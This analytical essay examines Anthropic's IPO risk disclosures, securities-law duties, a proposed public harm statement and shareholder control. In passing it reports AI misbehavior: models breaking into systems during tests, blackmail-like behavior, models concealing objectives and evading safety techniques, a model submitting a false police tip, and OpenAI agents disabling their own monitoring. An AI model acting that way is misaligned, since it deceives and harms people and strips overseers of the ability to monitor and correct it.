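The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus cover a broad range of risks but are not specific. For example, Anthropic warns that AI might concentrate power but does not disclose how much power it expects to have or what would limit that power.

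### Events and possibilities

Anthropic's lawyers seem to have written the prospectus with the Facebook ruling in mind. Under that ruling, a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", while many companies would have written only that their safeguards could be circumvented.

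| Subject | How Anthropic presented it | Public before the filing? |
|---|---|---|
| Models breaking into real systems during tests | Event | Probably, at least in part |
| Behavior resembling blackmail | Event | Yes, since May 2025 |
| People getting around safeguards | Event that may happen again | Yes |
| Models able to help weapon makers | Ability shown in models, harm still a possibility | The concern was |
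| Models undermining Anthropic's own research | Possibility | A general warning |
| Extinction | A concern that people have raised | Yes |

The account of the break-ins is the most useful of these because it describes specific acts that someone could check. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If its internal records contradicted that statement, and the difference mattered to investors, people who bought shares in the offering could have a claim. The same statement in a blog post would carry less legal risk, because investors suing over it would ordinarily have to show intent or recklessness.

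The warning about internal research is harder to assess. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including research on safety. The company warned that misaligned behavior "could undermine that work" or lead to models operating outside its controls. It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. So even an honest company might not be able to tell investors whether this risk had already occurred, and a securities rule that makes executives disclose what they know would not give them a reliable way to find out.

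According to ABC News, Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation on July 18, 2026. Neither Mills nor Ortutay mentions the tip among the incidents that Anthropic described to investors. A single false tip would probably be immaterial to a company of this size, so the law would not require Anthropic to describe it, even if the tip seriously affected someone whom detectives questioned because of it.

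### A second document for everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, bases his criticism on that difference. He acknowledges that Anthropic covered catastrophic risk, job losses, rogue agents and the concentration of power in its industry, but objects that each appears only as a possible cost to Anthropic. The company even lists its frankness as a risk, warning that its public statements about AI dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

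The passage on insurance illustrates his point. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. For shareholders, this means that the company might have to bear the loss itself, while for victims it means that there might be nobody able to pay compensation. The warning also weakens the hope, which Tomei and colleagues share, that insurers will make labs safer by charging careless ones more, because insurers cannot do this with policies they are unable to sell.

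Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its investor disclosures. He would build it partly on a register of AI harms that he compiled with Oxfam. The register's 103 entries come from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports. It ranks risks by severity and records who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready.

He is most specific about work. In his register, people who are supposed to supervise AI often come to rely on it too much and lose their own skills. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. His proposal would require the company to report what has worked to prevent both, including who checks the AI's output and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An outsider could test such a report much more easily than a warning that human oversight may fail.

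The proposal has some basis in existing law because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware requires these companies to report at least every two years on how they have promoted their stated benefit and the interests of the people their conduct materially affects. But the report is for stockholders, and Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results. A duty based on this law would also not cover Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which are ordinary corporations.

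Some of his examples weaken the case. He mentions a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. Anthropic did not cause these harms (the Kenyan workers labelled material for OpenAI), so it had no obvious reason to discuss them. A Public Risk Statement would need a rule for attributing harms to companies, which is difficult when several developers sell similar models and nobody knows which one a fraudster used.

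The usual reply is that Anthropic used its prospectus for its intended purpose. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that a company going public must state very clearly what investors are risking. Item 105 requires a company to explain how each risk affects the company or its securities, so a section about harm to Dutch families or Kenyan workers would have fallen outside that requirement.

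This reply is correct as a defense of Anthropic's lawyers, whom Chakravorti does not accuse of breaking any rule. It also supports his larger argument, because if a good prospectus properly leaves out the harm a lab's products do to other people, then even perfect compliance with securities law will not inform the public about that harm. He also argues that these harms could eventually cost shareholders money, but investors who agree with him don't need a second document. They can argue that the harms are already material and belong in the prospectus.

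### Who acted on the warnings

Some of the pressure on the labs came too early for the prospectus to have caused it. Before Anthropic published the filing, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who advises the city's pension funds on their investments, sent a letter urging a pause. He was acting on what the public already knew. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, responded after the filing, so it could have been reacting to the disclosures.

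On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the threat to humanity. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors that people might use its statements in this way.

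The suit is weak evidence that securities disclosure had an effect. The plaintiffs brought the same case against OpenAI, which has no public prospectus, so they did not need one to sue. They also did not have to own shares or show that anyone had misled investors. If the case continues, the prospectus could still help them, because Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss its own formal risk factors as exaggeration.

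Anthropic's offering raised more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, CBS News reported. The shares sold for $83 each and opened at $111.50 on Nasdaq on November 19, a 34 percent rise that briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

This does not prove that investors ignored the warnings. Anthropic had published them more than three weeks before trading began, so the $83 price could already have reflected them. A 1 percent chance of losing the entire investment would take only 83 cents off an $83 share, too little to detect beside a first-day rise of $28.50. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that investors face a unique challenge in weighing the technology's promise against its dangers, and the share price reveals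 little about how they did so.

The prospectus contains 93 pages of risk factors, but new shareholders who read them and want Anthropic to be more careful have little power to insist on it. According to the cover page, a company organized by the co-founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders' share is enough to decide the elections for the remaining seats, so outside shareholders could not elect a director against the founders' wishes even if they all voted the same way.

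The same arrangement protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to be less careful. Hart and Zingales's "amoral drift" depends on a bidder being able to buy control, and nobody can buy control of Anthropic without the founders' agreement. Lipton's worry that informed investors will press companies to favor investors over the public is also less serious when they cannot win a vote. But any safety improvement from disclosure at Anthropic will have to come mainly through lawsuits, customers, regulators and the founders, rather than shareholder votes.

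Some of those groups may punish caution. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. An investor who takes that risk factor seriously would want Anthropic to refuse such uses less often.

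### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which also owns a frontier lab, had to follow the same rule on risk factors, Item 105, when it went public in June. Its risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15 percent, even though they also had to cover rockets and satellites. Anthropic's took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28 percent. Page counts cannot show which company described its AI more honestly, but the gap suggests that Item 105 gives companies a lot of discretion.

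Anthropic had unusual reasons to be frank. It presents itself as the responsible AI company and courts business customers by emphasizing safety, so warnings that would embarrass a competitor fit its marketing. It had also published so much about its models' misbehavior that omitting the subject from the prospectus would have been legally dangerous. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have published in October 2026 if it had stayed private, but its record suggests that much of the safety content would have appeared anyway.

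Information that is already public can still have an effect when it is repeated in a securities filing, as mine safety records seem to have done. To tell whether this happens at Anthropic, researchers would need to know whether the company changed its testing or delayed a release because of something it had to disclose. The prospectus contains no evidence about this because it describes the company at the time of the sale. Anthropic's first annual report will be more informative because readers can see which risks the prospectus described as possible and the report describes as having happened.

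OpenAI would be a better test of whether the law can make a company disclose information it has not volunteered, but its draft registration statement is still confidential. OpenAI has said that its AI agents disabled their own monitoring, according to ABC News. If the company publishes a prospectus, investors will be able to check whether it describes this as a past event or only as a possible one.
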